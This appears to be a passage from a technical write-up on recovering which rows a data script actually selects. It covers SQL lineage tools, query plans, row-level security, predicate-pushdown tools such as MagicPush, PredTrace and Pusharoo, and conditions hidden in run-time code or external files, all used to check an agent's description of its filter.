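Moving a condition the other way can also change the result. Suppose a query joins on `school_id` alone and then has `WHERE s.postcode IS NULL`. It keeps applicants whose school is missing from the table or has no postcode. If the analysis applied the test to `schools` before the join, it would remove the schools with postcodes. Their applicants would have no match, so the join would keep them with a null postcode and the query would return every applicant.

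`EXISTS` tests whether a subquery returns any rows. The shortlist could use it in place of the join:

```sql
WHERE EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM schools s
              WHERE s.school_id = a.school_id)
```

`EXISTS` keeps each applicant at most once, whereas the join repeats an applicant if `schools` lists their school twice. An analysis that rewrites `EXISTS` as an ordinary join would miss this difference. `NOT EXISTS` excludes applicants who match the subquery, so a script that adds the subquery's `WHERE` clause to the outer one would wrongly require applicants to match it.

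`NOT IN` and `NOT EXISTS` handle NULLs differently, so an analysis that replaces one with the other recovers a different condition. A single NULL in the list of closed schools makes `NOT IN` exclude every applicant, while `NOT EXISTS` with an equality test ignores the NULL. `NOT EXISTS` also keeps applicants who have no school code, whom `NOT IN` drops unless the list is empty.

A `LIMIT` in the view prevents the analysis from merging it with the outer query. If the view selected the fifty highest scorers and the outer query then required three years' experience, the result could contain fewer than fifty people. Merging the two queries would apply the experience test before the cutoff and let in people from further down the ranking. The analysis has to keep the cutoff as a separate step, with one condition applied before it and another after.

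`QUALIFY` causes the same problem. A clause that keeps the five best applicants from each school compares applicants with one another, so a later test on experience can't move ahead of it. A later test on `school_id` can move ahead because it keeps or removes whole schools, so it doesn't change any remaining applicant's rank within their school.

### Measured accuracy

In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) checked SQLGlot's column lineage against a running database. They changed the values in one source column, reran the SQL and recorded which output columns changed. Across 13 projects, every link that SQLGlot reported was real, and it found 904 of the 958 links (94.4%) in which a source column supplied an output value. It missed links only in the simplest group of queries, not in the groups for joins and aggregates.

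That result leaves out 225 links in which a join or grouping column changed a total without supplying a value. SQLGlot's column lineage captured none of them. Kwok and colleagues exclude these links because this kind of lineage isn't designed to include them, and record such influences at table level instead. Counting them as misses would lower the share of links found to about 76%. Filter columns also influence results without supplying values, but the published breakdown has no category for them, so the 94.4% doesn't show how often an extractor finds a filter.

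Zhang, Miao and Wang demonstrate LineageX on a medical dataset with 26 base tables and 70 views, and compare tools on a small online-shop example, but give no accuracy figures for LineageX. In the shop example, SQLLineage attached four wrong columns to one view and missed four correct ones in another. GPT-4o found the columns that took their values from a changed column, but missed those the changed column affected only through a join condition.

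DataHub compared its parser with two others on about 7,000 `SELECT` queries and 2,000 queries that create tables, and reports that its own did much better. The comparison measured the share of queries for which a parser produced any lineage, and only DataHub's parser had access to the schemas.

Language models can extract lineage from scripts that mix several programming languages, which an SQL parser can't read. *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 50 scripts from Microsoft written in SQL, Python and C#. Experts had annotated the lineage of 1,700 output columns. An answer scored zero if its format or its set of source columns was wrong. Otherwise, it scored up to 1 depending on how closely its tables, transformation code and aggregations resembled the experts'.

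| Model | Instructions only | One example | One example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.418 | 0.673 | 0.767 |
| GPT-4o | 0.284 | 0.654 | 0.759 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.355 | 0.623 | 0.734 |

Scores generally fell as the scripts became more complex. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But Yin and colleagues define lineage as source columns, source tables, transformations and aggregations. This definition doesn't include filters, so a model could get full marks for `shortlist.score` without mentioning the rule on gaps.

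### Query plans and logs

Before a database runs a query, it converts the text into a *plan*, a tree of steps such as scanning a table or joining two. By then it has resolved all names and replaced views with their definitions. PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN` command prints the plan without running the query. In simplified form, the plan for the shortlist could be:

```text
Limit 50
  Sort by score, descending
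    Join on school_id
      Scan schools
      Scan applicants
        Filter: (gap_months IS NULL OR gap_months <= 12 OR score >= 85)
                AND (years IS NULL OR years >= 3) AND score >= 70
```

The rule on gaps now appears next to the other tests, even though the analyst never looked up the view. LineageX can also use `EXPLAIN`, which Zhang, Miao and Wang added to resolve ambiguous table and column names. In a real plan, the tests may be spread over several steps, for example if the database uses an index to find high scores. The analysis then has to collect them, treating joins and limits as carefully as before.

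A plan can also contain conditions that aren't in the query or in any view. With *row-level security*, an administrator attaches a condition to a table and the database applies it to every query by certain users. For example, a recruiter might see only applicants from their own region:

```sql
CREATE POLICY own_region ON applicants
USING (region = current_setting('app.region'));
```

Once row-level security is enabled on `applicants`, PostgreSQL adds this test to the recruiter's queries on the table. The agent that wrote the query may not know about the test, and the results omit people from other regions without an error. The plan includes the test only if the user who requests it is subject to the policy. By default, PostgreSQL exempts the table's owner, and when a query reads the table through a view, it applies the policies for the view's owner. Someone checking the agent's work should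 therefore run `EXPLAIN` from the agent's account, with the same settings.

Functions can still hide conditions. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) notes that a parser can't determine which columns a stored procedure reads, because they may not appear in the statement that calls it. The paper suggests inserting the procedure's code before parsing, or keeping a separate lineage record for each procedure. A query plan often doesn't reveal the condition either, because it may contain only the function's name.

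Lineage tools that start from query plans don't necessarily keep the filter conditions. OpenLineage's integration for Spark, a system for processing large datasets, builds column lineage from Spark's query plan. It replaces operations such as filters and joins with placeholder expressions that link to the columns involved. The resulting record has a `FILTER` label but omits the condition, even though the plan contained it in full.

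Query logs contain the SQL that the database received, including queries that a script assembled from strings while running. They also show which version of a query ran last, which a notebook may not. DataHub reads these logs from systems such as BigQuery, Snowflake and Redshift. But a logged query refers to the view `current_applicants` only by name. If someone has changed the view since the query ran, the current definition gives the wrong condition, and the analysis needs the last `CREATE VIEW` statement from before the query. That statement may be months older than the query, and by default DataHub reads only the last full day of the log.

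## Restating a late filter in terms of the original columns

Suppose the applicants script contained these two lines:

```python
joined["score"] = joined.score * 0.9
kept = joined[joined.score >= 70]
```

The first line replaces each score with 90% of its value before the second line applies the cutoff of 70. The filter therefore requires a score of about 77.8 in `applicants.csv`, even though the second line looks just like the agent's "a score of 70 or more". Someone who scored 75 on the test has 67.5 after the first line and fails.

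Many scripts filter on a column that they have computed or changed, while a description usually refers to the columns in the original file. The analysis therefore has to restate the filter as a condition on the input before the two can be compared. Database systems solve nearly the same problem with *predicate pushdown*, which replaces a filter on a computation's output with an equivalent filter on its input. This lets them discard rows before doing time-consuming work on them.

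### Substituting the computed column

Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Predicate Pushdown Synthesis*, give a simple case. A script selects premium items, takes 10% off their prices and keeps those that still cost at least 900. Replacing the computed column with the expression behind it gives a condition on the original price:

```text
discounted ≥ 900
price × 0.9 ≥ 900
price ≥ 1000
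```

The whole script therefore keeps an item if its category is "premium" and its price is at least 1,000. A solver could use the second line as it is. The third is easier for people to read, but rounding can make this kind of step incorrect for values right at the boundary.

When a script overwrites a column, as in the scores example, the analysis needs separate names for the old and new values. Otherwise it would recover "score ≥ 70" and confirm a false description.

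Substitution also works for non-numeric columns. One notebook from Yan and colleagues turns a `status` column into a column of zeros and ones for each status, then keeps the rows with a 1 under "Left". The equivalent condition on the original column is status = "Left". Another notebook replaces "HongKong" with "China" in a column of countries, then drops the rows for "U.S.". The replacement never creates or removes a "U.S.", so the condition on the original column is country ≠ "U.S.". MagicPush, Yan and colleagues' pushdown tool, finds this short form, whereas plain substitution would include the replacement in the condition.

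Each of these steps turns one input row into one output row. But if a script computes the best score at each school and then filters the schools, an output row depends on several applicants, so there is no single expression to substitute.

### How MagicPush finds an input condition

MagicPush, which also supplied the 14 core operators for pandas, handles such steps by proposing conditions and checking them. Let Op be a step in the script and F a filter on its output. MagicPush looks for a filter G on the input such that

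```text
F(Op(T)) = Op(G(T))    for every table T
```

In words, filtering after the step gives the same table as filtering before it. The search goes as follows:

1. Collect building blocks. Some come from F, with each computed column replaced by the expression behind it. Others are the `if` tests inside Op and their negations.
2. Combine the blocks with "and" and "or" into candidates for G, and try the most restrictive ones first. MagicPush doesn't look at the data, so it judges this by the number of comparisons.
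3. Check whether the equation holds for the candidate. If it does, G can replace F.
4. If it doesn't, check the weaker equation F(Op(T)) = F(Op(G(T))). If this holds, G can go in front of the step, but F has to stay behind it.
5. If both checks fail, try the next candidate. If no candidate works, return "true", which removes no rows.

One of Yan and colleagues' examples groups sales records, finds each group's highest revenue on a weekend day and keeps the groups where that revenue exceeds 1,000. MagicPush takes the condition `revenue > 1000` from the filter and the restriction to weekends from the `if` test in the function that finds the maximum. It combines them into `weekend ∧ revenue > 1000`, although the filter tests only revenue.

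To check a candidate, MagicPush runs both sides of the equation on a small table with symbols in its cells. Each row has an extra symbol that is true while the row exists. A filter changes this symbol to an expression such as s₁ ≥ 85, where s₁ is the score in that row, instead of deleting the row. The solver Z3 then looks for values that make the two outputs differ.

For example, this code finds the schools whose best applicant scored at least 85:

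```python
best = applicants.groupby("school_id")["score"].max()
strong = best[best >= 85]
```

The natural candidate is score ≥ 85, applied before the grouping. It passes for a school with two applicants. If both scored less than 85, the original code drops the school, and the new code has no rows left for it. If at least one scored 85 or more, both versions return the higher score.

In a longer script, MagicPush starts at the filter and works back one step at a time, so the G for one step becomes the F for the step before it. At a join, it finds a separate condition for each table.

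### From a small table to tables of any size

A symbolic table covers every possible value but only a fixed number of rows, so testing a candidate condition on one is, on its own, a bounded check. Suppose a script adds up revenue by month and keeps the months with more than 1,000. The candidate `revenue > 1000` passes on every one-row table, because the sum of one row is that row's revenue. It fails on a table with two rows of 600 in the same month, because the script keeps the month, whose sum is 1,200, while the candidate removes both rows.

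Two rows aren't always enough either. In Yan and colleagues' Top3 example, a script sorts a column v in ascending order, takes the first three rows and then keeps those with v > 2. The candidate is to apply v > 2 before the sort. On a table with two rows, taking the first three has no effect, so the candidate passes. Now take four rows with the values 0, 1, 2 and 3:

| Order of steps | After the filter on the input | First three rows | Result |
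|---|---|---|---|
| Original script | (none) | 0, 1, 2 | empty |
| Candidate | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The candidate is wrong, but a table with fewer than four rows can't show it. For the applicants' `nlargest(50)`, the symbolic table would need 51 rows.

MagicPush extends its proof for the small table to tables of any size by induction. For each kind of operator, Yan and colleagues identified preconditions under which a proof for tables of up to N rows also gives a proof for N + 1 rows. MagicPush checks these preconditions as well as the small table.

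There is no precondition for steps that handle each row separately. A table of N + 1 rows is a table of N rows plus one more, and if the equation holds for both parts, it holds for the whole, so checking it on one symbolic row is enough.

Steps that combine rows, such as taking a maximum, need a table with two rows and four preconditions. Here they are for the best score at each school, with F as "best score ≥ 85" and G as "score ≥ 85":

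- The order of the rows doesn't affect the result.
- For any table with at least two rows, some smaller table gives the same result. For a maximum, removing a row that isn't needed for the maximum will do.
- Two groups of rows fail F when combined exactly when each fails on its own. If the best score overall is below 85, so is the best score in each group, and vice versa.
- If the whole passes F, leaving out rows that fail G doesn't change the result. Scores below 85 can't affect a maximum of 85 or more.

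The sum by month violates the third precondition, because two rows of 600 each fail the filter on their own but pass when summed. MagicPush would reject that candidate without a larger table.

For a cutoff, the precondition is roughly that if F removes any of the top K rows, G must also remove every row ranked below them. If the applicants script applied "score ≥ 70" after the cutoff at fifty, the filter could safely move ahead of it. Everyone ranked below an applicant who scored under 70 also scored under 70, so nobody new could take the freed places. A test on years of experience can't move ahead of the cutoff, as with the SQL view that contained a `LIMIT`.

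Yan and colleagues verified their proofs with Coq, a proof-checking program. The method can still reject a correct candidate. For example, a count violates the second precondition because a smaller table never has the same number of rows. MagicPush works around this by adding a column that records how often each row occurs and summing that column.

### MagicPush on notebook code

MagicPush could handle 99.7% of 1,000 functions that notebooks passed to pandas, and 92.9% of operators. Almost a fifth of those functions called a library, but MagicPush can often treat such a call as an uninterpreted function, without analyzing the library's code. If a script computes the day of the week from a date and keeps the weekends, the recovered condition is "dayofweek(date) is 6 or 7".

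Yan and colleagues also ran MagicPush on their sample of 200 notebook pipelines, all of which their parser could translate. It moved a filter to the input in 105 of them, compared with 74 for a set of rules collected from earlier research and existing systems. In 42 of the 105 pipelines, MagicPush's condition was more restrictive than the one the rules produced, and it was never less restrictive. MagicPush usually took less than a second.

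In some of the other 95 pipelines, the filter came straight after the data was loaded, so it already referred to the original columns. In others, neither MagicPush nor the rules could move the filter. Yan and colleagues don't report how many pipelines were in each group. Conditions are easiest to recover in the first group and hardest in the second, so 105 out of 200 is not a success rate for recovering them.

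### PredTrace: from one output row to its sources

PredTrace, the tool that Lin and Yan built for row lineage, uses pushdown on a condition that names a single output row. Suppose the shortlist contains someone with six years' experience, no gap and a score of 91, from school 12 in postcode 75011. PredTrace starts with

```text
years = 6 ∧ gap_months = 0 ∧ score = 91 ∧ school_id = 12 ∧ postcode = "75011"
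```

and pushes this back through the script. At the join, it splits into a condition on `applicants` with the first four parts and a condition on `schools` with the school code and postcode. Running the two conditions on the files returns the source rows.

This is harder if the script drops a column. Without `school_id` in the output, the condition on `schools` would contain only the postcode and might return several schools. Before the script runs, PredTrace detects such cases and modifies the script to save an intermediate table, here the joined one, which supplies the missing school code.

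If nobody can rerun the script, PredTrace has to work without the saved table. It runs the incomplete conditions on the source files and collects the values of the join columns in the rows it finds. It then uses the values from each table to filter the other, and repeats this until the results stop changing. In one of Lin and Yan's examples, the condition on a table of orders returns orders 1, 3, 4 and so on, while the condition on the items returns orders 2, 3, 4 and so on. After one round, PredTrace has removed orders 1 and 2 because each appears in only one of the two results.

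Lin and Yan tested PredTrace on 70 notebook pipelines, with up to 234 operators each, and on the 22 queries of TPC-H, a standard database benchmark. It could trace rows in all of them. On the TPC-H queries, PredTrace's false-positive rate without saved tables averaged 6.6%, compared with 70.7% for pushing the condition down only once. The rate was zero for 18 queries and 80% for one. The four queries with false positives contain `NOT EXISTS` conditions or similar tests, where values from one table can't narrow down the other.

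PredTrace can help check a description when the output contains only computed columns. It traces each selected row back to its source row, and any source row that doesn't fit the description is a counterexample. This check finds only people whom the script kept but the description excludes.

### Pusharoo: an input filter and a remaining filter

Zhang and colleagues' tool, Pusharoo, handles functions that carry information from one row to the next by treating each function as a fold over the rows. In their main example, the function finds a team's two highest scores, and the script then keeps the teams for which both exceed 90. The fold's running result, or state, is two numbers that start at minus infinity, and each new score may replace one of them.

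No test on a single row can replace this filter, since one row doesn't show whether the team has another high score. Pusharoo therefore splits the filter in two:

- an *input filter*, score > 90, which removes rows before the function runs;
- a *remaining filter* on the function's output, which only checks that there is a second-highest score.

The input filter leaves only scores above 90, so the remaining filter doesn't need to check them again. Pusharoo looks for the strongest input filter, then for the weakest remaining filter that works with it.

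To prove that a split is correct, Pusharoo considers two copies of the function. The full copy processes every row, and the reduced copy skips the rows that fail the input filter. Their states can differ along the way. After scores of 80 and 95, the full copy has 95 and 80, while the reduced copy has 95 and minus infinity. Pusharoo needs an invariant that relates the two states and meets four conditions:

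1. It is true at the start.
2. It stays true when both copies process a row that passes the input filter.
3. It stays true when only the full copy processes a row, because the row fails the input filter.
4. At the end, it guarantees that either both copies pass their final filters with the same result, or both fail.

In the example, a central part of the invariant is that the copies agree on any of the top two scores above 90. The difference between 80 and minus infinity is then harmless, because neither exceeds 90.

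Pusharoo also uses failed proofs to decide how to change a candidate. Suppose it tries score > 95 as the input filter. Both copies have processed one score of 97, and the next row has a score of 92. The full copy includes the 92 and the team passes, but the reduced copy skips it and the team fails. The filter must accept the 92, so Pusharoo drops the test against 95 and continues with score > 90.

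Zhang and colleagues tested Pusharoo on 150 combinations of a function and a filter. There were 26 functions, 19 from programs for Spark and 7 from pandas code, which they translated by hand into Pusharoo's own language. Pusharoo found a solution for all 150, with a median time of 1.6 seconds:

| Result | Number | Remaining filter |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 11 | none |
| Partial | 52 | the original filter |
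| Split | 87 | weaker than the original filter |

Zhang and colleagues had kept only combinations for which some pushdown was possible, so the perfect score doesn't mean that Pusharoo can handle any filter. They couldn't run MagicPush because parts of its code were unavailable, but they estimate that it could handle at most 22 of the 150. This doesn't contradict MagicPush's 99.7%, because the two test sets were chosen differently. MagicPush was tested on a random sample of notebook functions, while Zhang and colleagues chose functions that work on whole tables and left out those that process each row separately.

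The 11 exact results matter most for recovering conditions, because in the other 139 cases the input filter alone doesn't describe the selection. Pusharoo chooses its conditions from a finite list, which it builds from the final filter and the tests in the function's code. It returns the strongest input filter it can build and prove from this list, but a stronger one may exist.

### Why a valid input filter can be too wide

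MagicPush and Pusharoo were built to speed up queries, so their input filters only have to leave the final result unchanged. A valid input filter may therefore be wider than the effective predicate, letting through rows that a later step will drop. For example, the filter "true" is always valid if the original filter stays in place.

In one MagicPush example, a notebook assigns each record a category by searching a text field for "Finance", then "Software", and so on through fourteen tests. It then keeps the records in the categories "Software" and "Data". After trying more than a thousand candidates, MagicPush returned the condition that the text contains "Software" or "Data". A text that contains both "Finance" and "Software" meets this condition, but the search stops at "Finance" and the filter drops the record. The condition is safe for speeding up the query as long as the original filter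 runs afterwards, but it is too broad to describe which records the notebook keeps.

Branches also widen the input condition. When a script can take either of two branches, MagicPush joins their input conditions with "or", so the input contains everything either branch may need. To recover the effective predicate, the analysis must also keep the branch test.

Even when G fully replaces F, the step between them still runs and may drop rows itself. In the applicants script, pushing `keep` back through the `merge` gives the condition E on `applicants`. The merge still removes people whose school isn't in `schools.csv`, so the effective predicate also has to require that the school is in that file.

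An analysis that uses these tools should therefore report which equation it proved and add the conditions of the steps that the filter was moved past. If it proved only the weaker equation, part of the selection rule is still in the late filter left in its original place.

### The top fifty as a condition on a row and a table

The last line of the applicants script, `kept.nlargest(50, "score")`, cannot be restated as a condition on a single row. An applicant with a score of 80 may be on the shortlist one month and miss it the next, even though her row hasn't changed. But a condition that refers to both her row and the whole table can still describe the selection exactly.

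Let a be an applicant, and let *position* be a row's place in the file. To keep the formula short, assume that `schools.csv` lists each school once. Then:

```text
pass(a)      =  E(a) ∧ a's school_id appears in schools.csv

ahead(b, a)  =  score of b > score of a
                ∨ (score of b = score of a ∧ position of b < position of a)

shortlisted(a)  =  pass(a)
                   ∧ fewer than 50 applicants b have pass(b) ∧ ahead(b, a)
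```

The second part of `ahead` breaks ties by position in the file. Suppose 48 people who pass have scores above 80 and four have exactly 80. The two remaining places go to the first two of those four in the file. The third has 50 people ahead of her, 48 on score and two on position, so she is not selected.

The agent's description mentions the top fifty but omits how the script breaks ties. If the script called `nlargest` with `keep="all"`, it would include everyone tied for last place. The formula would then compare only the scores, and the shortlist could have more than fifty people.

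Most tables have no column that records row position. An analysis can add a column of row numbers when it reads the file and track it through every later sort.

The formula also shows that a mistake about one group of applicants can affect others. Suppose exactly fifty people without long gaps pass `keep`, and the lowest score among them is 72. Ten more people have enough experience and scores of 78, but also long gaps. The script drops those ten and shortlists the fifty. According to the description, the ten should compete too, so the person with 72 would come sixtieth and lose her place. She is eligible under both the description and `keep`, and only her competitors differ, so a witness for this kind of difference consists of a row and the table around it.

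A condition on the row alone is enough for some purposes. Everyone on the shortlist meets `pass`, so an analysis can report that condition, though some people who meet it may not be shortlisted. No stronger condition on the row covers everyone who could be shortlisted, because anyone who meets `pass` would be shortlisted if she were the only applicant in the file. Nothing in an applicant's row can guarantee her a place, because however high her score is, a file could contain fifty eligible people with the same score ahead of her.

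Lineage has the same gap. Under Lin and Yan's definition, a shortlisted applicant's lineage is only her own row and her school's row. It omits the applicants she beat, although removing or adding some of them could change who gets the last places.

If the only question is what happened in one particular run, the analysis can fill in the numbers. Suppose the fiftieth person on the shortlist had a score of 83 and was in row 1,204 of the file. Then for that file, the condition is

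```text
pass(a) ∧ (score > 83 ∨ (score = 83 ∧ position ≤ 1204))
```

This is again an exact condition on a single row, but it is valid only for that file, because other applicants would give different numbers.

### Duplicates and group averages

The same approach works for `drop_duplicates`. It keeps row a if

```text
there is no row b with  position of b < position of a
                        ∧ b equals a in every column
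```

`drop_duplicates` treats two missing values as equal, unlike an ordinary comparison. Since the two rows are identical, the output looks the same whichever one pandas removes. PredTrace can't distinguish them either, so it returns both as sources. To find out whose row was removed, the analysis needs either an ID column in the file or the row numbers, and `drop_duplicates` must leave those added numbers out of its comparison.

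Scripts also use this function to choose one row from each group:

```python
ranked = applicants.sort_values("score", ascending=False)
best = ranked.drop_duplicates("school_id")
```

Now `drop_duplicates` compares only the school codes, so it keeps the first person from each school in the sorted table, the one with the highest score. An applicant stays if nobody from her school is ahead of her in that table. If two people from a school share the highest score, which one stays depends on how the sort orders them. The default sort in pandas isn't guaranteed to keep tied rows in their original order, so the analysis can't assume that the earlier one stays unless the script specifies a stable sort.

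The condition also depends on which rows are in the table at this point. If the script removed duplicates by school before calling `keep`, the best scorer from a school might fail for lack of experience, leaving nobody from that school even if the runner-up met every requirement. The condition therefore has to specify whether b ranges over all applicants or only those who pass `keep`.

Group averages need a calculation over other rows instead of a count. This filter keeps people who did at least as well as the average applicant from their school:

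```python
average = applicants.groupby("school_id")["score"].transform("mean")
kept = applicants[applicants.score >= average]
```

`transform` gives every applicant the average for her school. As a condition:

```text
score of a  ≥  (sum of score of b) / (number of such b)

where b ranges over all applicants with a's school_id and a recorded score
```

The average includes the applicant's own score. If three people from a school scored 60, 70 and 80, the average is 70, and the person with 70 stays. When a fourth person with 90 applies, the average rises to 75 and the person with 70 drops out.

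A filter on the average, such as "keep schools with an average of at least 75", keeps or removes a whole school at once. Applying the threshold to individual scores instead would be wrong. A school with scores of 60 and 100 has an average of 80 and passes. If the script first removed scores below 75, the school would still pass, but its average would be 100 and the applicant who scored 60 would be missing. Whether her row is kept depends on the average score of all applicants with her school code, including her.

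## Code built at run time and conditions kept outside the script

The condition for the shortlist requires an applicant's school to be in `schools.csv`, but the script's text doesn't reveal which schools those are. A script can also keep the whole test somewhere else:

```python
rule = open("rule.txt").read()
kept = joined.query(rule)
```

The pandas method `query` takes a condition as text, such as `"years >= 3 and score >= 70"`, and keeps the rows that meet it. When a script reads this text from a file, the script contains the call to `query` but not the condition.

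The two main limits on recovering a condition from source code are that some code doesn't exist until the script runs and that some values come from outside the script. Recording what happens during a run helps with both, but the resulting condition covers fewer cases.

### Python code that appears only during the run

Several features of Python let a script decide at run time which code to execute:

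| Code | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|
| `eval(rule)` or `exec(rule)` | Python runs whatever code is in the string `rule` |
| `getattr(joined.score, op)(70)` | `op` picks the comparison: "ge" is "at least", "lt" is "below" |
| `pd.DataFrame.nlargest = top_rows` | every later call to `nlargest` runs `top_rows` instead |
| `joined.query(rule)` | pandas takes the condition from the string `rule` |

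The third line is easy to overlook because it could be in a helper module that the script imports. The script's own last line would still look like an ordinary cutoff at fifty.

If `rule` or `op` is a fixed string in the script, an analysis can substitute it. Otherwise, most tools skip the construct. *PyCG* (2021) presents a tool that builds a *call graph*, a record of which functions can call which. The tool ignores code passed to `eval` and the effects of `getattr`. *A Library for Representing Python Programs as Graphs for Machine Learning* (2022) offers only a "best-effort" analysis, partly because a program can redefine even addition while it runs.

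An analysis that misses a call to a row function also misses the condition inside it. *DyPyBench* (2024) compares PyCG's call graphs with the calls that 39 Python projects made while running their tests. PyCG had found only 49% of those calls. Of the called functions missing from its graphs, 59% were methods of built-in types, such as `"abc".strip()`, and about 12% were missing only because PyCG and the tool that recorded the calls named functions differently, so `eval` wasn't the main reason. A filter analysis can cover the built-in methods by modelling them, so the share of filters it would miss can't be estimated from the 49%.

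Calls to a program's own functions can be harder to find. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, ran two command-line programs and recorded which functions executed. In one, the static analyser Joern had found no route from the start of the program to 123 functions, but 113 of them ran. In the other, 19 of 24 such functions ran. Both are programs for which Joern's call graph disagreed with a hand-built one, so these rates don't apply to Python programs in general.

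Most of the missing calls in the second program came from a single loop that goes through a list of classes and creates an object from each. A filter script could do something similar:

```python
for check in [enough_experience, gap_rule, enough_score]:
    joined = joined[joined.apply(check, axis=1)]
```

`gap_rule` doesn't appear in the `apply` line, so an analysis that can't work out the possible values of `check` might treat `gap_rule` as unused code and leave it out of the condition. A few missing calls can hide many functions from an analysis. In the first program, adding four missing calls to the graph connected 50 of the 113 functions.

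Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski also tried changing "unreachable" to "unknown" wherever the graph looked incomplete around a function. This corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts and 15 of the 19, but none of the five that concerned possible security flaws. Running the script is therefore a useful check on any function that the analysis reports as unused.

Newer tools are better at reporting what they couldn't resolve. *CPyGraph* (Chen and Li, 2026) analyses bytecode, the lower-level instructions that Python translates a program into. It found all 1,020 expected facts about 201 small test packages that come with it, and it marks unresolved behaviour in its output instead of dropping it. A filter analysis needs these marks because an unresolved call could remove rows.

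### Queries with holes

Scripts often assemble SQL from pieces of text:

```python
sql = "SELECT * FROM applicants WHERE years >= 3"
if strict:
    sql += " AND gap_months <= 12"
sql += " AND score >= " + str(cutoff)
rows = pd.read_sql(sql, connection)
```

The complete query appears nowhere in the script, but most of its text does. A string analysis starts at the line that sends the query and works backwards through the assignments to `sql`. It produces one query for each route through the code and puts a numbered *hole* wherever it doesn't know the text:

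```text
strict:      ... WHERE years >= 3 AND gap_months <= 12 AND score >= ?0
not strict:  ... WHERE years >= 3 AND score >= ?0
```

If h is the value in the hole, the condition is

years ≥ 3 ∧ (¬strict ∨ gap_months ≤ 12) ∧ score ≥ h

where ¬ means "not". It has two unknowns, but it already shows that the script may reject people with long gaps.

Anderson and Hills describe this method for PHP in *Supporting Analysis of SQL Queries in PHP AiR*. Their analysis first removes code that has no effect on the query. It then links each variable in the query to the places that define it and labels each link with the branch conditions that must hold. The analysis uses these labels to rule out impossible queries, such as one that combines text from both sides of an `if`. An ordinary SQL parser would reject a hole such as `?0`, so Anderson and Hills modified one to accept holes wherever an expression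 can appear.

How much of the condition the analysis can recover depends on where the hole is. With `score >= ?0`, only the threshold is missing. With `?0 >= 70`, the column is missing, and the analysis can list every numeric column as a candidate. With `WHERE ?0`, the whole condition is missing. Anderson and Hills tested their work on 17 PHP systems with 2,607 calls to one query function. Most holes stood for values or names, and few stood for a whole clause.

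A hole that looks like a number may contain more than a number. Suppose `cutoff` comes from a settings file as the text `70 OR gap_months > 24`. The query then ends in

```sql
AND score >= 70 OR gap_months > 24
```

SQL applies `AND` before `OR`, so this keeps everyone with a gap of more than two years, whatever their experience or score. The recovered formula is correct only if the hole contains a single value. A script can guarantee this by converting `cutoff` to a number first, or by sending the value to the database separately from the query text. Otherwise, the analyst has to state the assumption.

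Loops are also difficult because a script that adds `AND school_id <> ...` once for each school on a list can produce a query with any number of parts. Anderson and Hills's analysis cuts the loop and leaves the variable as a hole, so `?0` can stand for a series of exclusions.

*SQLInspect* (Nagy and Cleve, 2018) describes a similar tool for Java. On a business application of almost 800,000 lines, the tool extracted 3,579 possible queries from 1,978 places in the code in under three minutes. In another application, one place had 512 possible queries, as many as nine independent `if` statements would produce. In these tests the tool considered at most 100 branches and ten levels of nesting. The output would omit any query beyond these limits, so a condition built from it is checked only within them. Nagy and Cleve measured speed and the number of queries extracted, but not how many the tool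 missed.

### Logging the code that ran

Every hole has a value during a run, so a wrapper around `query` can log each complete string before passing it on. For `eval` and `exec`, Python's audit hooks can call a user-supplied function whenever the program compiles or executes code. Database query logs record the text of SQL queries. The recorded text then goes through the usual analysis as though the programmer had written it in the script.

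The query text alone may not be enough. In `joined.query("score >= @cutoff")`, the `@` refers to a Python variable, so the log must also record the value `cutoff` had when the query ran. Baziotis and colleagues use similar information in Dias, the tool that speeds up pandas code. Its run-time checks receive a snapshot of the interpreter's state along with the matched code.

A logged condition is exact for the run that produced it. If the log contains `score >= 75`, the agent's "70 or more" was wrong for that run, even if later runs use a different condition. The log doesn't cover branches that the run didn't take. If a row function calls `eval` with different text for each row, the log contains a separate condition for each applicant, and one applicant's condition may not apply to the next.

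Logging also has to be set up before the run, because it can't recover a string from a run that has finished. The analyst must either execute code that nobody has read or rely on a log from the agent's own machine. Someone could also use these features to hide a rule deliberately, which is another reason to report an unresolved string as unknown instead of assuming that it contains no filter.

### The policy inside `schools.csv`

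Every line of the applicants script is readable, yet part of its condition is still missing. For the `merge` line, the analysis recovers

school_id ∈ S

where ∈ means "is in" and S is the set of codes in `schools.csv`, including a missing code if the file has one. This is exact for any version of the file. But if the file lists every school in the country, the merge removes hardly anyone, and if somebody has cut it down to forty partner schools, it may remove most of the applicants. The code is identical in both cases.

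The agent's description doesn't mention schools. If the solver treats S as unknown, it will return an applicant who meets the description but whose school isn't in S. This witness shows that the description isn't correct for every possible file. It would be correct on this point only if S contained every applicant's school code. A database can guarantee that with a foreign key, which rejects any applicant whose school code isn't in the other table, but two CSV files have no such rule.

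The alternative is to save a copy of the file and fill in S. The condition is then exact for every possible applicant, as long as the script uses that copy. It might be "school_id is 3, 7, 12, ..." and continue for 400 codes, which a solver can handle easily but a reader would learn very little from. The other columns may help. If every school in the file has a postcode starting with 75, the file probably covers only Paris. To confirm that this is the rule, the analyst needs to check a fuller list of schools for any in Paris that are missing from `schools.csv`.

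Often another script produced the file, for example with this line:

```python
all_schools[all_schools.accredited].to_csv("schools.csv")
```

Analysing that script as well replaces the 400 codes with "the school is accredited". The list of accredited schools is also outside data, but the condition is now a policy that readers can compare with the description. If someone edited the file by hand, there is no code to analyse, and the policy may not be written down anywhere.

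The copy has to date from the run, because someone who downloads `schools.csv` a month later may get a different S without noticing. A script can prevent this by recording the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents. A later copy with the same hash is almost certainly identical to the file the script read.

### Settings, clocks, random numbers and network calls

A threshold can also come from a configuration file or from an environment variable, a named setting that the operating system passes to a program:

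```python
cutoff = int(os.environ.get("MIN_SCORE", "70"))
kept = joined[joined.score >= cutoff]
```

The 70 here is only a default, which applies if nobody has set `MIN_SCORE`. On a server where the setting is 75, someone who reads the script will think that the filter matches the description, although it doesn't. The analysis can treat the setting in three ways:

| Treatment of `cutoff` | Recovered condition | Valid for |
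|---|---|---|
| Keep it as a named parameter m | score ≥ m | every row and every setting |
| Fill in a saved copy of the settings | score ≥ 75 | every row, under those settings |
| Log the values during the run | score ≥ 75 | that run, and only the code it reached |

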